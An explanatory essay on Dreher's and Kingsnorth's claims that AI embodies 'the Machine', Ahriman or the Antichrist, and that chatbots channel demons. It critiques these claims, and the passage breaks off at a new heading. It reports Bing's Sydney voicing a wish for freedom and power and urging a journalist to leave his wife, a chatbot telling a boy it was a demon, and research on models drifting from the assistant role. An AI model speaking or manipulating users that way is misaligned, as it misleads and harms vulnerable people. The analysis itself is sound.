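# Rod Dreher and Paul Kingsnorth on AI and "the Machine"

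## Who are Dreher and Kingsnorth, and what is "the Machine"?

Rod Dreher is an American conservative journalist, and Paul Kingsnorth is an English novelist and former environmental activist. Both converted to Orthodox Christianity, and both consider artificial intelligence a spiritual danger as well as a technical or economic one. Kingsnorth uses "the Machine" to mean technological civilization as a single system, together with the human drive for control that he sees behind it. He regards AI as its latest stage and has suggested that AI may be giving a body to the Antichrist, the final opponent of Christ in Christian teaching. Dreher has adopted much of this vocabulary and argues that people who talk to chatbots may be in touch with demons.

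### Two careers

According to John Gray (2025) in *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth*, Kingsnorth studied history at Oxford, was arrested at protests against road-building, and went on to work with Greenpeace. At one protest he chained himself to a bridge. According to The Bridgehead's *The Last Dregs of Christendom*, the New Statesman named him one of Britain's ten leading troublemakers in 2001, and in 2003 he published a book on how globalization destroys historic cultures.

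He then fell out with the movement. In 2009 he co-founded the Dark Mountain Project, a group of writers and thinkers who rejected environmentalists' narrow focus on cutting carbon and wanted people to recognize a soul in nature. By 2017 he was calling sustainability "an entirely human-centered piece of politicking" in his essays (quoted in Berry, 2017, *Paul Kingsnorth Ditches False Hope for "Dark Ecology"*). By then he had moved to a smallholding in County Galway, Ireland, where he cuts grass with a scythe.

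Kingsnorth moved from atheism through Zen Buddhism, animism and Wicca (a modern pagan religion) to the Romanian Orthodox Church. In "The Cross and the Machine", a 2021 essay for the religious magazine First Things, he described his conversion as something that happened to him against his will. One turning point came when he fell ill and could not join his fellow pagans in a ritual. His suspicion of AI appears earlier, in his novel *Alexandria* (2020), where a demon-like AI promises people immortality in a digital world.

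Also in 2021, Kingsnorth started a Substack newsletter, The Abbey of Misrule. Its essays became the book *Against the Machine: On the Unmaking of Humanity*, published in September 2025. On his website, under *What People Say*, he calls the book the culmination of two decades of writing and thinking. *Rerouting to find meaning*, a review in Resurgence, describes how its four-part argument moves from the roots of the West's cultural malaise to the origins of the Machine, then to what the Machine's values are destroying, and finally to a guide for "practical and spiritual survival and resistance".

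Dreher grew up in Louisiana and was a Methodist and then a Catholic before he became Orthodox. He blogged for years at The American Conservative, then moved to a near-daily newsletter, Rod Dreher's Diary. In *The Benedict Option* (2017), he told conservative Christians that they had lost the wider culture and should build communities, schools and habits of prayer that could outlast it, as St Benedict's monks had done after the fall of Rome. For *Live Not by Lies* (2020), he interviewed Christians who had lived under Soviet communism, and warned of a "soft totalitarianism" in which employers, technology companies and social pressure would do much of what the secret police once did. *Living in Wonder* (October 2024) is about perception more than politics. Dreher thinks modern people have lost the sense of God's presence in the world and can get it back. In *The Paul Kingsnorth Interview, Part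 I*, he told readers that he had gone to Galway to interview Kingsnorth for that book.

That loss is called disenchantment, which Carlos Eire (2026), in *After Disenchantment*, defines as the "progressive eclipse" of belief in a spiritual and supernatural realm by a materialism that has no room for one. Both men seek re-enchantment through Christian prayer and worship, but Kingsnorth has doubts about the standard story of disenchantment. In a 2021 newsletter essay, he followed the historian Eugene McCarraher, who argues that the West never stopped worshipping but replaced its old god with a new one, which it called the economy. Dreher reprinted long extracts from the essay in *Man Against The Machine*, a blog post for The American Conservative. On Eire's definition, AI is one more mechanism in a world emptied of spirits, whereas on Kingsnorth's account people have been serving something all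 along and have lately been building AI for it.

### From impulse to system to god

Kingsnorth defines the Machine while discussing Lewis Mumford, the American critic of technology who wrote *The Myth of the Machine* (1967–70). Kingsnorth calls it "a tendency within us, made concrete by power and circumstance", which gathers into a "huge agglomeration of power, control and ambition". He regards cars, laptops and robot mowers as its products rather than its essence. Rhys Laverty, who quotes the passage in Mere Orthodoxy, also quotes Kingsnorth's description of the Machine today as "an intersection of money power, state power and increasingly coercive and manipulative ...", which Kingsnorth says is at war with roots and limits.

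The first layer of the Machine is the impulse to refuse limits. Bodies age, distances take time to cross, and land yields only so much, but people wish it were otherwise. A reviewer quoted by Althouse (2025) noticed that Kingsnorth puts large language models in the same class as genetic engineering and progressive ideas about gender. He sees each as an attempt to get past what used to be a hard natural limit.

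The second layer is the system that people build when they act on the impulse. Mumford called it the "megamachine", and his first example was ancient Egypt, where the pharaohs organized people into the working parts of a machine for building pyramids. In the 2021 essay, Kingsnorth listed eleven characteristics of the modern system, including a large urban population that depends on the system and so defends it, an economy that treats efficiency as the main measure of value, a communications network that can both persuade people and track them, and a drive to replace human parts with technological ones. In the book, he states the goal as "total human control over a totally human world" (quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Witness to the Great Unsettling*).

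The third layer is spiritual. Mumford had already remarked that communities exert themselves to the utmost only for "what they regard as a great religious end". He concluded that when a society makes such sacrifices for economic growth, growth has become its god. Mumford's point can be read as a sociological claim that what people treat as holy governs them, but Kingsnorth also suspects that something real receives the sacrifices.

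Kingsnorth takes from Jacques Ellul, the French sociologist and lay theologian, the idea that technology is one thing and not many. Ellul called it "technique", which he defined as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity; Technoccult's *More on Technology Critic Jacques Ellul* gives the definition together with Doug Hill's explanation of it. Technique need not involve a device. A hospital practises it by allotting eight minutes to each patient because that yields the best throughput. Kingsnorth was reading Ellul well before the newsletter began, since *Dark Ecology* names Ellul among the critics who might oblige Kingsnorth to change his life. He later described governments' response to Covid as "pure technique, all the way down", meaning that officials steered a whole population by a few carefully chosen numbers. Ellul's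 influence also explains why Kingsnorth rejects the belief that technology is neutral and that everything depends on the user, which he lists as one of the Machine's core values.

Most of the book is history, and its modern part starts with the enclosure of common land. English villagers had long grazed animals and gathered fuel on shared land. Landowners fenced it off, and people who had partly fed themselves went to work for wages. Kingsnorth, following an eighteenth-century observer, says they traded a "comfortable … partial independence" for the life of hirelings, and he thinks capitalism has repeated that trade across the world ever since. In the Cleveland Review of Books' *What Moloch Wants*, Aaron Labaree retells this history and highlights other episodes: Descartes cutting open live dogs to see how the mechanism worked, the Industrial Revolution, and the American "Black Ships" that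 arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open itself to trade. Kingsnorth sees the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank as today's Black Ships. His history ends with AI, the subject of his essay "The Universal," which he first published in April 2023.

A smartphone shows how the layers fit together. The wishes behind it are old, and each is harmless on its own: to talk to someone out of earshot, to look something up without going to the library, and never to get lost or have to wait. Each is a wish to be free of a limit, and Mumford lists the effort "to conquer space and time" first among the things that drive the megamachine.

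But the phone is useless by itself. It is an end point of what Kingsnorth calls the Grid: the cables, satellite links and data centres that carry its owner's messages and record details of their life. People first carry phones for convenience, but once enough of them do, shops and councils start to assume that everyone does. Bari Weiss mentions cashless parking meters in *How We Lost Ourselves to Technology*, and a driver without a phone may have trouble using one.

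A Christian owes God attention in prayer, but most people now give their attention to a screen many times a day. Kingsnorth believes that someone receives it. Charles Carman summarizes this idea in *The Cassandra of ‘The Machine’*, published in The New Atlantis, writing that to look into these "obsidian-black rectangles" is to attend to something, "and to someone". Kingsnorth was dismayed to find monks using smartphones on Mount Athos, the Orthodox monastic peninsula in Greece. "Even here, I thought, even them," he recalled.

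A reader can accept the earlier steps without accepting this last one. The earlier steps depend on facts that can be checked, such as where the data goes and whether the meter takes coins. Labaree sees the same bowed heads on a New York subway train and feels some of the same revulsion, but concludes that the passengers are "not summoning anything".

### Is it only another word for modernity?

Reviewers who disagree about nearly everything else in the book agree that its central concept is very broad. Charles Repp, in his Philosophy Now review *Against the Machine by Paul Kingsnorth*, takes the Machine to be the sum of the cultural forces "otherwise known as 'modernity'". The reviewer in Crisis Magazine's *Against the Machine?* (2025), a Christian who shares much of Kingsnorth's alarm, finds the Machine and modernity almost indistinguishable and lists what the Machine either is or has helped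 to cause: AI, climate change, transgenderism, imperialism, leftism, conservatism, open borders, nationalism, and cars. Carman calls some of the larger claims "too vague to call either correct or incorrect". He also wonders who is free of the Machine if its mark is a drive for ambition and control.

"We could simply call this process modernity," Kingsnorth writes, but he prefers "the Machine" because a machine is what it feels like. That is a fair reason for choosing a name, but it doesn't give a doubter a claim to test.

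It is also unclear when the Machine began. Repp notes that Kingsnorth traces it to the collapse of Christendom but then finds it in ancient Egypt, and the Crisis reviewer has it beginning as soon as Adam and Eve leave Eden. Separating the three layers removes some of the contradiction, because an impulse can be as old as humanity while the system that now serves it is recent. Laverty reads the book in roughly this way. He argues that the Machine is more than "technology + sin", because only modern conditions have let people build a world around this particular sin. But if the impulse is permanent, it is hard to avoid the Crisis reviewer's question of how anyone can live "unconformed" to a tendency within themselves.

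Despite his doubts, Carman offers the best defence of leaving "the Machine" vague. He compares Kingsnorth to a woman in an Agatha Christie story who tells Hercule Poirot that she is being slowly poisoned. Her evidence is thin, Poirot delays his journey by a day, and she dies. Slow harm looks ambiguous until it is too late, so waiting for a precise account may be fatal. This is a sound argument for taking Kingsnorth seriously, but a weaker one for his concept, because the woman would still have needed to know which dish was poisoned in order to avoid it.

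Other critics think Kingsnorth has the balance of good and harm wrong. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him for The New York Times in November 2025, in an episode titled *‘This Is the War Against Human Nature’*. According to the episode listing, "The Case for Modernity" takes up about nine of the fifty minutes. Adam Plaiss, in *Against Against the Machine*, writes about his son, who fell seriously ill in Chicago in 2016. Decades of research and campaigning by parents had produced a drug the family could get without going bankrupt. It gave the boy a 5% chance of a normal life, and he got one. Labaree adds that people living in the comfortable independence of the 1700s also suffered a good deal of malnutrition, illiteracy and death in childbirth. Gray objects that eight billion people now depend on the Machine for their existence, and that most would probably die if it stopped.

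Kingsnorth acknowledges the abundance. "We modern creatures", he writes in a line that City Journal quotes, "are people with everything and nothing all at once." He complains that we have meanwhile lost what he calls the four Ps: past, people, place and prayer. This answers part of the objection, because longer lives are not necessarily better ones, and a man can be grateful for antibiotics and still think his culture has lost its way. It does not answer Gray's objection, because Kingsnorth proposes no replacement for the system that feeds everyone. He told Weiss that "there's no five-point plan to save the world", and he recommends personal measures instead, namely strict limits on the technology one uses and perhaps small communities of people who keep them. He told Douthat that his concern for the natural world had "subsided a little" since he became a Christian, because a Christian does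 not believe that everything is finally in human hands. A believer may find that consoling, but the people who saved Plaiss's son acted as though the outcome was in human hands.

Whether the concept explains anything particular about AI depends on which layer of it is meant. The account of the system deserves some credit for prediction. In June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kingsnorth wrote of a drive to replace human parts with technological ones in all areas of life, and of a creed that opposition is naive because there is no alternative. Both are recognizable in the AI industry now, but a hand-weaver would have recognized them just as easily when the power loom arrived. The account predicts that AI will spread and that its makers will call it inevitable, but it doesn't explain how AI differs from earlier machines or which uses of it are worse than others. On this account, a program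 that reads X-rays and the robot priests that Kingsnorth objects to both extend the system. Labaree's rival explanation, that people automate things out of convenience, greed and "sheer simian shortsightedness", covers the same facts without a Machine.

The claims Kingsnorth makes only about AI, and not about earlier technologies, are spiritual. In "The Universal", he writes that computers are "not just machines" but "a body whose mind is in the process of developing". Labaree, who has no religious belief, thinks Kingsnorth's book makes little sense without the spiritual element. He finds the Machine too broad an idea to mean anything in secular terms, because nothing obvious connects internet shopping, the scientific method and the fencing of the commons. A single will behind them would connect them, and Kingsnorth suggests whose will it might be.

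## How does Kingsnorth connect AI with Ahriman and the Antichrist?

Kingsnorth makes the connection in "The Universal", an essay from his newsletter. He shortened it for The Free Press in July 2023. Touchstone, a Christian magazine, printed it the same year as *AI Demonic*, and it became chapter 22 of *Against the Machine*. He asks what force lies behind the screens and wires of the internet, and works through four questions: why digital technology feels so revolutionary, what impulse makes people build it, whether talk of spirits is more than a metaphor, and how to live with the answer.

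### A chatbot called Sydney

The essay starts from a feeling that some line had been crossed in the 2020s. Kingsnorth's main example is a two-hour conversation in February 2023 between Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, and Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, internally named Sydney. The chatbot produced fantasies about nuclear war, told Roose to leave his wife, and wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive, adding a purple emoji with devil horns. Kingsnorth reads the transcript as "some being struggling to be born".

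The Roose episode is weaker evidence than it looks. Roose had just brought up Carl Jung's idea of a hidden "shadow self", and the chatbot presented its complaints as what such a self might feel if it had one. A language model continues a text in whatever way its training makes likely, and its training material includes many stories about captive machines that want to escape. Mere Orthodoxy's *AI and the Forces of Darkness* reports that the columnist Ezra Klein explained the episode similarly: Roose wanted to see the AI get weird, and it had already learned how from human fears. The same explanation covers a smaller incident in the book, which Muehlenberg (2026) quotes in *The Machine, AI, and Transhumanism*. A magazine editor asked a chatbot for a sermon and got a prayer as well. "Funny how that keeps happening," Kingsnorth comments. But preachers often end sermons with a prayer, so a program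 that imitates sermons will often do so too.

Kingsnorth takes most of his facts about AI from a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, and some of them differ from their original sources. He writes that over half of those developing AI systems see at least a 10% chance of human extinction. The figure comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two machine-learning conferences and received 738 responses. Half of those who answered one question gave at least a 10% chance that humans would lose control of AI and that this would end in extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The respondents were therefore researchers in general, not just those developing AI systems, and the question covered more than extinction. Many researchers do share the worry, though.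 *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

He also writes that ChatGPT had the "theory of mind" of a seven-year-old by November 2022. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, including when they are wrong. The claim comes from the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski, who reported in early 2023 that the best models of the previous year performed at the level of seven- to nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman of Harvard then showed that the skill was fragile. If a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", someone who cannot see inside will expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model's answer was still that the person would expect chocolate. In 2024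 Kosinski published a stricter test, in which a model had to get eight versions of each story right. The November 2022 model solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kingsnorth was right that the ability was growing fast. He also calls it "a key indicator of consciousness itself", but a test of whether a system can predict what a mistaken person will do doesn't measure experience.

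The claim about Persian changed most in Kingsnorth's retelling. Harris and Raskin had said that engineers trained a model on text from the whole internet, in many languages, and then taught it to answer questions only in English. Larger versions turned out to answer in Persian too. Kingsnorth writes that AIs started speaking Persian "having secretly taught themselves", but their training text had included Persian from the start. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) offers a likely reason for this ability. It traces how one model finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and shows that the model uses largely the same internal features for the idea in all three. Larger models share more of these features between languages, so a skill learned in English carries over.

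Kingsnorth overstated chatbot use when he claimed that "billions" of people were using chatbots daily in July 2023. OpenAI counted about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users that November. He also passed on a warning that AI might soon out-persuade any human, which has come partly true. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, given a few personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the online debates where the two sides weren't equally persuasive, but those humans were ordinary paid participants.

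Even after correction, these facts still describe systems that improved quickly and that their makers did not fully understand. But nearly every error makes the systems seem more like someone learning in secret.

### Who is ushering in what?

Kingsnorth draws on Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, to explain what digital technology extends. McLuhan held that every invention extends a human capacity, as a club extends the fist and a wheel the legs. In 1964 he wrote that electric media had extended "our central nervous system itself", and that the last stage would be the technological simulation of consciousness. Kingsnorth later describes this as the nervous system "of some new consciousness", whereas McLuhan meant ours. McLuhan, a Catholic, went further in a private 1969 letter to the philosopher Jacques Maritain, where he called the electric information environment "a blatant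 manifestation of the Anti-Christ". Kingsnorth could have made more of that letter than of the passage he quotes.

Next Kingsnorth asks why people build things they are afraid of. Klein had asked AI developers this and reported that many of them, when pressed, felt a responsibility to "usher this new form of intelligence into the world". Because an usher shows somebody in, Kingsnorth asks whom the developers are showing in. But "usher" is Klein's word, from his summary of many conversations. Kingsnorth also makes the phrase stronger as he repeats it. Later in the same essay, the "new form of intelligence" has become "a new consciousness", still inside quotation marks, and in *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*, an interview with Sayers (2025), he remembers it as "this new being".

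Kingsnorth then turns to people who speak of building God. Martine Rothblatt, an American entrepreneur who founded a transhumanist religion called Terasem, says "we are making God", and the writer Elise Bohan uses almost the same words. Ray Kurzweil of Google, asked whether God exists, replied, "Not yet." Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, thinks that technology as a whole, which he calls the "technium", has tendencies of its own. Kingsnorth had been suspicious of Kelly for years. In an earlier essay, *Planting Trees In The Anthropocene*, he recalls realising a quarter of the way into Kelly's *What Technology Wants* that he was "reading a religious text". By May 2022, he was treating the technium as a respectable modern name for what St Paul called powers and principalities (Kingsnorth, 2022).

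These beliefs matter to the case because people who hope to build a god may fund and design things that nobody else would. But they are evidence only of what those people hope for, and Kingsnorth uses them selectively. He trusts Rothblatt and Kurzweil when they say something is coming, but not when they identify it as God. If they are wrong about its identity, they may also be wrong that it is coming at all. A New York Times essay of January 2026, which Currier quotes on a copyright blog, points to a plainer explanation, which is that people have slipped into thinking about AI in ways they "normally reserve for deities", even if they never connect it with religion.

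### Steiner's Ahriman and Black's computer

Readers of the newsletter kept telling Kingsnorth to read Rudolf Steiner, the Austrian occultist who founded a movement called anthroposophy. In *The Ahrimanic Deception*, Steiner (1919) told a Zurich audience that three spiritual beings enter human history by taking human bodies. Lucifer did so in Asia around 3000 BC and gave the pagan world its wisdom. He draws people out of themselves, into fanaticism and false mysticism. Ahriman does the opposite, making people "dry, prosaic, philistine" and persuading them that only matter exists. Christ, whose incarnation falls between theirs, helps humanity keep the two influences in balance.

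Steiner did not think Lucifer was simply evil and credited him with the beauty of Greek culture. He believed Ahriman's influence had been growing since the fifteenth century and would lead to Ahriman's incarnation in the West during the third millennium. In Steiner's account, Ahriman prepares for this by getting people to mistake the mathematical picture of the universe for the whole truth, setting parties and nations against each other, and letting economists and bankers rule. Kingsnorth's Machine has much the same features.

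Steiner took only the name Ahriman from Zoroastrianism, and the balance with Christ in the middle is his own idea. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Ahriman*, the original figure is a demon and God's adversary, opposed to a good spirit in the oldest hymns and to God himself in later books.

Kingsnorth writes, "I don't buy Steiner's theology," but he is intrigued by Ahriman as "the spiritual personification of the age of the Machine". Before him, the Russian Christian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev also wrote about Ahriman and, according to The Center for Sophiological Studies, was never completely sold on Steiner. Kingsnorth can use the figure without accepting Steiner's doctrine, but some of what he leaves out would be awkward for him. Steiner said that avoiding modern science to protect oneself from Ahriman would be the "very falsest conclusion". He also said that Christians who rely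 on the Gospel alone and reject his spiritual science were the beginning of Ahriman's flock. And he repeatedly said that Ahriman would appear "in human form" rather than as a network.

Kingsnorth takes the link between computer networks and Ahriman from David Black, an American programmer and follower of Steiner. He dates Black's paper, *The Computer and the Incarnation of Ahriman*, to 1986, but the Rudolf Steiner Bookstore lists a 38-page booklet with that title from June 1981. Black had noticed that long hours at a computer made his thinking more exact but also shallower and less tolerant of ambiguity. He concluded that electricity was the beginning of Ahriman's "substantial body" and the computer his "functional body".

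Kingsnorth is impressed that Black foresaw the internet, but Black had written software for its forerunner, the ARPAnet, by the time he left Harvard in 1972, so his foresight is less surprising. His argument connecting circuits to a spirit is stranger. In passages in the Rudolf Steiner Archive, he argues that thought underlies light, and that people recognise this when they draw a light bulb to show that somebody has an idea. A transistor, he says, works instead with electricity, or "ahrimanic light". A cartoonist's convention is too little evidence for that claim. Black's fellow believers still took to the idea, while Black himself went into venture capital. *Spiders, Dragons and Foxes*, a critic's website, quotes the anthroposophist Sergei Prokofieff calling the computer and internet industry the most effective way to prepare for Ahriman.

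Kingsnorth combines Black's idea of a body with McLuhan's nervous system, Kelly's technium and Klein's account of developers. He finds "the same story" in all of them, in which the machines are a body that is beginning to come to life. He says the internet is its nervous system, and everything people put into it day and night is building its mind. In the longer version, which Mere Orthodoxy quotes, something is "crawling towards the throne".

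### Do the witnesses agree?

The apparent agreement among Kingsnorth's sources is weak evidence that they are describing a real being, because they describe different things. McLuhan described an extension of humanity, Klein's developers a new intelligence, and Black a spirit. Their accounts match only after Kingsnorth replaces the nouns they used. The accounts are also not independent, since Black set out to apply Steiner to computers, and Kingsnorth's readers sent him to Steiner because they had already noticed the likeness.

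Someone who shares none of Kingsnorth's sympathies would be a better witness. Pinchbeck suggests Nick Land, a philosopher who wants technological change to accelerate and whom Pinchbeck calls Kingsnorth's "polar opposite". Land and Kingsnorth both describe an entity that uses people to build itself a body. But Land has long drawn on occult writing and horror fiction, so even these two may have taken the image from the same older sources. Kingsnorth acknowledges that this fear has shadowed us at least since *Frankenstein*. If people would talk this way about any vast system that nobody fully understands, whether or not a spirit was involved, we can't use their descriptions to determine whether one is.

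The idea of a body coming to life doesn't depend on a spirit. In a 1993 paper that Kingsnorth discusses in Touchstone, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge listed several ways superhuman intelligence might arise. One was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". If that happened, Kingsnorth would be right that a body could come to life, but he would still have to show that its mind was a demon's.

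Kingsnorth's answer to all this is that he never offered a proof. "I won't try to prove anything," he writes near the start of the essay, and he told Sayers that it was "a kind of a feeling". That is a fair defense of an intuition, but in the Free Press version he goes on to write that "it seems obvious to me" that something is being ushered in. In the book, as quoted by Tyson in *Book Review*, he writes "it feels to me as if". His evidence supports the book's wording, but it gives readers who don't share the feeling little reason to adopt it.

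### From Ahriman to Antichrist

As a Christian who rejects Steiner's theology, Kingsnorth needs another name for whatever is coming, and he offers "AntiChrist" in chapter 20, two chapters before "The Universal". He writes that Silicon Valley's prophets never see what many a saint could tell them, which is that AI "can sound like just another way of saying 'AntiChrist'". The line is a pun, and he hedges it with "can sound like". He says that three modern writers would have understood, and he takes something different from each.

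Kingsnorth takes the theology from Ivan Illich, the Catholic priest and social critic. In *What Progress Wants*, he explains that Illich thought the "mystery of iniquity", St Paul's phrase for the evil at work before the end, had been "hatching" for centuries and spread more easily in secular disguises. Illich therefore considered the modern age the most obviously Christian of all, rather than post-Christian, and perhaps close to the end of the world. Kingsnorth takes Moloch, the god who demanded human sacrifice, from the poet Allen Ginsberg, who saw him in industrial America.

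The third is René Guénon, a French metaphysician who converted to Islam and became a Sufi. In *The Reign of Quantity and the Signs of the Times* (1945), he argued that the West had come to treat only what can be measured as real. Hoyt, in *Is AI the Anti-Christ?*, finds Guénon's phrases in the headings of Kingsnorth's book, with "Western Deviation" in the title of Part One and "Age of Iron" in that of chapter 21. Tyson goes further and says that the reign of quantity is what Zoroastrians called Ahriman. That idea owes more to Steiner than to Zoroaster, since Steiner made Ahriman a spirit of calculation. Guénon's own book provides a link to the Antichrist rather than to Ahriman, because towards its end he describes a counterfeit spirituality with the Antichrist at its head.

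When Sayers read the passage about the body back to him in September 2025, Kingsnorth answered, "I'll stand by that." But he would not say whether the mind was the Antichrist, a man, something demonic or something that humans can create, and he doubted whether humans can create a mind at all. He warned that it is "very easy to predict the rise of the Antichrist every five minutes". Christians have usually expected the Antichrist to be a person, as Steiner expected Ahriman to be, so Kingsnorth's doubt on this point keeps him closer to tradition than Black's talk of a body made of computers would.

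Kingsnorth did suggest waiting to see, telling Sayers that over the next five years either AI would prove to be a bubble or the world would enter "very uncharted territory". A burst bubble would be evidence against his view, but powerful AI would be weaker evidence for it, because many engineers who don't believe in demons also predicted it. There is no sign that he has since changed his mind. Touchstone published his article discussing Vinge in its November/December 2026 issue, under the title "Against the Machine", but it is a reprint from his newsletter.

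Some Christian reviewers accept the demonic reading. Tyson argues that AI gives demonic intelligences an opening because nobody can see how large language models reach their answers. He attributes the models' power partly to "quantum" processing, but they run on ordinary chips, and not knowing how a machine works isn't evidence that a spirit controls it. Casey Shutt, the Oklahoma pastor who wrote the Mere Orthodoxy essay, is more careful. He largely agrees with Kingsnorth but thinks the question will probably stay open until the end of time. He answers the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's view that AI is a tool and not a creature by saying that a spiritual intelligence could use a tool.

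Shutt also quotes a simpler argument from Kingsnorth that doesn't depend on Steiner or Sydney. If demons exist and want to draw people away from God, they will work through technology, because that is the best way to get people's attention. This is reasonable for someone who already believes in demons, but it applies just as well to television. At most, it supports the claim that demons use AI to tempt people, and it gives no reason to think that AI is the final enemy.

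Hoyt, a Catholic, wishes that Kingsnorth had said "Antichrist" more firmly. He thinks Kingsnorth avoided the word, but Kingsnorth uses it in chapter 20. Hoyt argues that because Christ is the Word made flesh, "Anti-Christ" should mean the separation of word from flesh. In his view, AI fits this definition exactly because it produces language without a body, a place or a death. This version is easier to discuss than Kingsnorth's because it doesn't require a hidden being. Hoyt also fears that AI will never have a body, whereas Kingsnorth fears that it is acquiring one.

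Ryan Fairchild, a Latter-day Saint and technology lawyer, resists calling technology the Antichrist. In Wayfare's *The AntiChrist Is Hiding Inside Your Smart Fridge*, he argues that if technology and progress really are the Antichrist, Christians should be burning their computers, whereas Kingsnorth ends by asking them to set limits and seek God. Fairchild agrees with that advice but thinks it is too mild for the charge, and he suspects that Kingsnorth's Antichrist is only "an amorphous metaphor". Kingsnorth had raised a similar problem himself in 2023, writing that if the danger is truly spiritual, moderation "is not going to cut it". At the time, his own rules included having no smartphone and switching off the computer at weekends.

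## Why does Dreher think chatbots can be channels for demons?

On the first page of *Living in Wonder*, Dreher introduces a devout lawyer who saw a UFO over a field and, years later, is "sorting things out with an exorcist". *The Old Magic is Still About*, a friendly essay on the book, quotes the line as one that may put some readers off. The line is representative of Dreher's thinking, though, because he suspects that UFOs and AI, which both look like technology, may be the work of spirits.

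Dreher starts from the traditional Christian teaching that God, angels and demons act in the world now as they did in the Bible. Brad East, a theologian at Abilene Christian University, sums up Dreher's book this way in Christianity Today's *Make Christianity Spooky Again* (2024), and broadly agrees with it. But Dreher also warned an audience at Samford University in Alabama that "you can make the search for the enchanted a false spirituality." This helps explain how he can call the internet "a vast disenchantment machine" and still suspect that spirits speak through it. People who have lost God may still want the supernatural, and may accept a false form of it.

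The counterfeit appears most clearly in Dreher's chapter on UFOs. According to Religion News Service's *Rod Dreher's 'Living in Wonder' is a cry for mystery* (2025), he uses the work of Jacques Vallée and Seraphim Rose to argue that aliens are malicious beings who want to enslave and destroy humanity. In *Passport to Magonia*, Vallée, an astronomer, compared modern UFO reports with old stories of fairies and religious visions and found similar encounters in all of them. Rose, an American Orthodox monk who died in 1982, called the visitors demons who appear in whatever form the age will believe. If he was right, they would appear as spaceships in an age that trusts technology, and perhaps later as talking computers.

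### Who called it a Ouija board?

At the book's launch at Samford on October 21, 2024, Dreher said, "These are demons that mean us no good," as Embry (2024) reported for the university. He added that "folks who work in AI believe in them" and think AI can serve as a high-tech Ouija board. Three days earlier, also at Samford, he had said that some Silicon Valley leaders believe there is a higher intelligence in AI.

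One likely source is an investor known only as "Simone". Diana Walsh Pasulka, a professor of religious studies, profiles her in *Encounters* (2023), a book about people who believe they have met nonhuman intelligences. Dreher interviewed Pasulka before it came out, while he was preparing his own book, and The European Conservative published the interview as *UFOs and Aliens Are (Probably) Not What You Think*. He found the chapter on Simone the most unnerving. As he understood Simone, the "aliens" are intelligences from outside space and time who communicate with us through AI. He asked whether AI was then "like a high-tech Ouija board".

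Pasulka didn't take up the comparison. She offered what she called her "translation" of Simone's belief, in which the nonhuman intelligence is a kind of knowledge that seeks to expand and has long expressed itself through receptive people. Simone thinks this is good news, and compares the arrival of AI to the French Revolution because it gives ordinary people access to knowledge that elites used to keep for themselves.

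There are no demons in that account. If Simone is the source of the Samford remark, Dreher has described a hopeful investor as "folks who work in AI" and credited them with a comparison that he himself had put to Pasulka. He may have had other people in mind too, but knowing how to build a chatbot or invest in one doesn't qualify anyone to identify a spirit.

East, a Christian, makes a similar complaint. He has no difficulty with the miracles in *Living in Wonder*, but thinks Dreher "begins to lose his moorings" on aliens, the government and Silicon Valley, where he is "too deferential to insiders". East says Christians should start from doubt on these subjects, as the apostle Thomas did. The Catholic Herald's reviewer was tempted to dismiss Pasulka's *Encounters* as "a very silly book" and found no revelations in it. Pasulka told Dreher that the most sophisticated UFO researchers don't draw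 conclusions about what the phenomena are.

### The demon with the smiley faces

In 2023 Dreher wrote in his newsletter about a YouTube video in which a father described his son's conversation with a chatbot. According to RealClearReligion's *Is AI Demonic?*, the boy asked whether the chatbot was a disembodied spirit, and after some back and forth it answered that it was a demon and that its father was Satan, but that it was a nice demon.

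Patheos' *Are Demons Using AI?* quotes the journalist John Daniel Davidson describing what appears to be the same exchange. The boy was thirteen, and the program was designed to imitate celebrities. It used smiley faces in every sentence. It claimed to be thousands of years old and to like using AI because it had no body. It promised not to lie to him, torture him or kill him, and tried to get him to reveal more about himself.

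Like Sydney, the program Davidson describes was continuing a text. Language models are trained on material that includes ghost stories, exorcism scenes and tales of captive machines. Further training then teaches a model to write the part of one character, usually a helpful assistant. In a conversation, the user's words become part of the text that the model has to continue. A boy who asks a program whether it is a disembodied spirit makes the text more like a story in which the answer is yes. If the program gives a spooky reply, that reply also becomes part of the text, and the next one has to fit it. Davidson's detail about the celebrities matters most because a program whose job is to play characters is even less likely to stay in the assistant's role. The smiley faces and the promise not to torture anyone may have come from a model that was continuing a demon story but had been trained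 to be polite.

Dreher himself has quoted a short version of this explanation. His 2026 newsletter post *The Atlantic Profiles Your Working Boy* reprints part of a New Yorker article about Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In the article, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey compares the model to a writer. "We want an author who only ever writes about one character," he says, because an author who gets bored with the assistant character might add blackmail to improve the story.

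Lindsey had also helped measure the effect. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu, Jack Gallagher, Jonathan Michala and colleagues had three openly available models play 275 characters, from editors to ghosts, and recorded the models' internal activity for each. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the usual assistant. When the researchers directly altered a model's activity to move it away from the assistant, it became more likely to say it was someone else, and a large change often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Ordinary conversations could also move a model in this direction, most often when users pressed it to reflect on its own nature or were emotionally vulnerable.

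The boy asked the first kind of question. Nobody ran this experiment on his chatbot, so the results can't prove what happened in 2023, but they show that a model can start to sound like a spirit for reasons that researchers can find and change.

### Torres and the severed head

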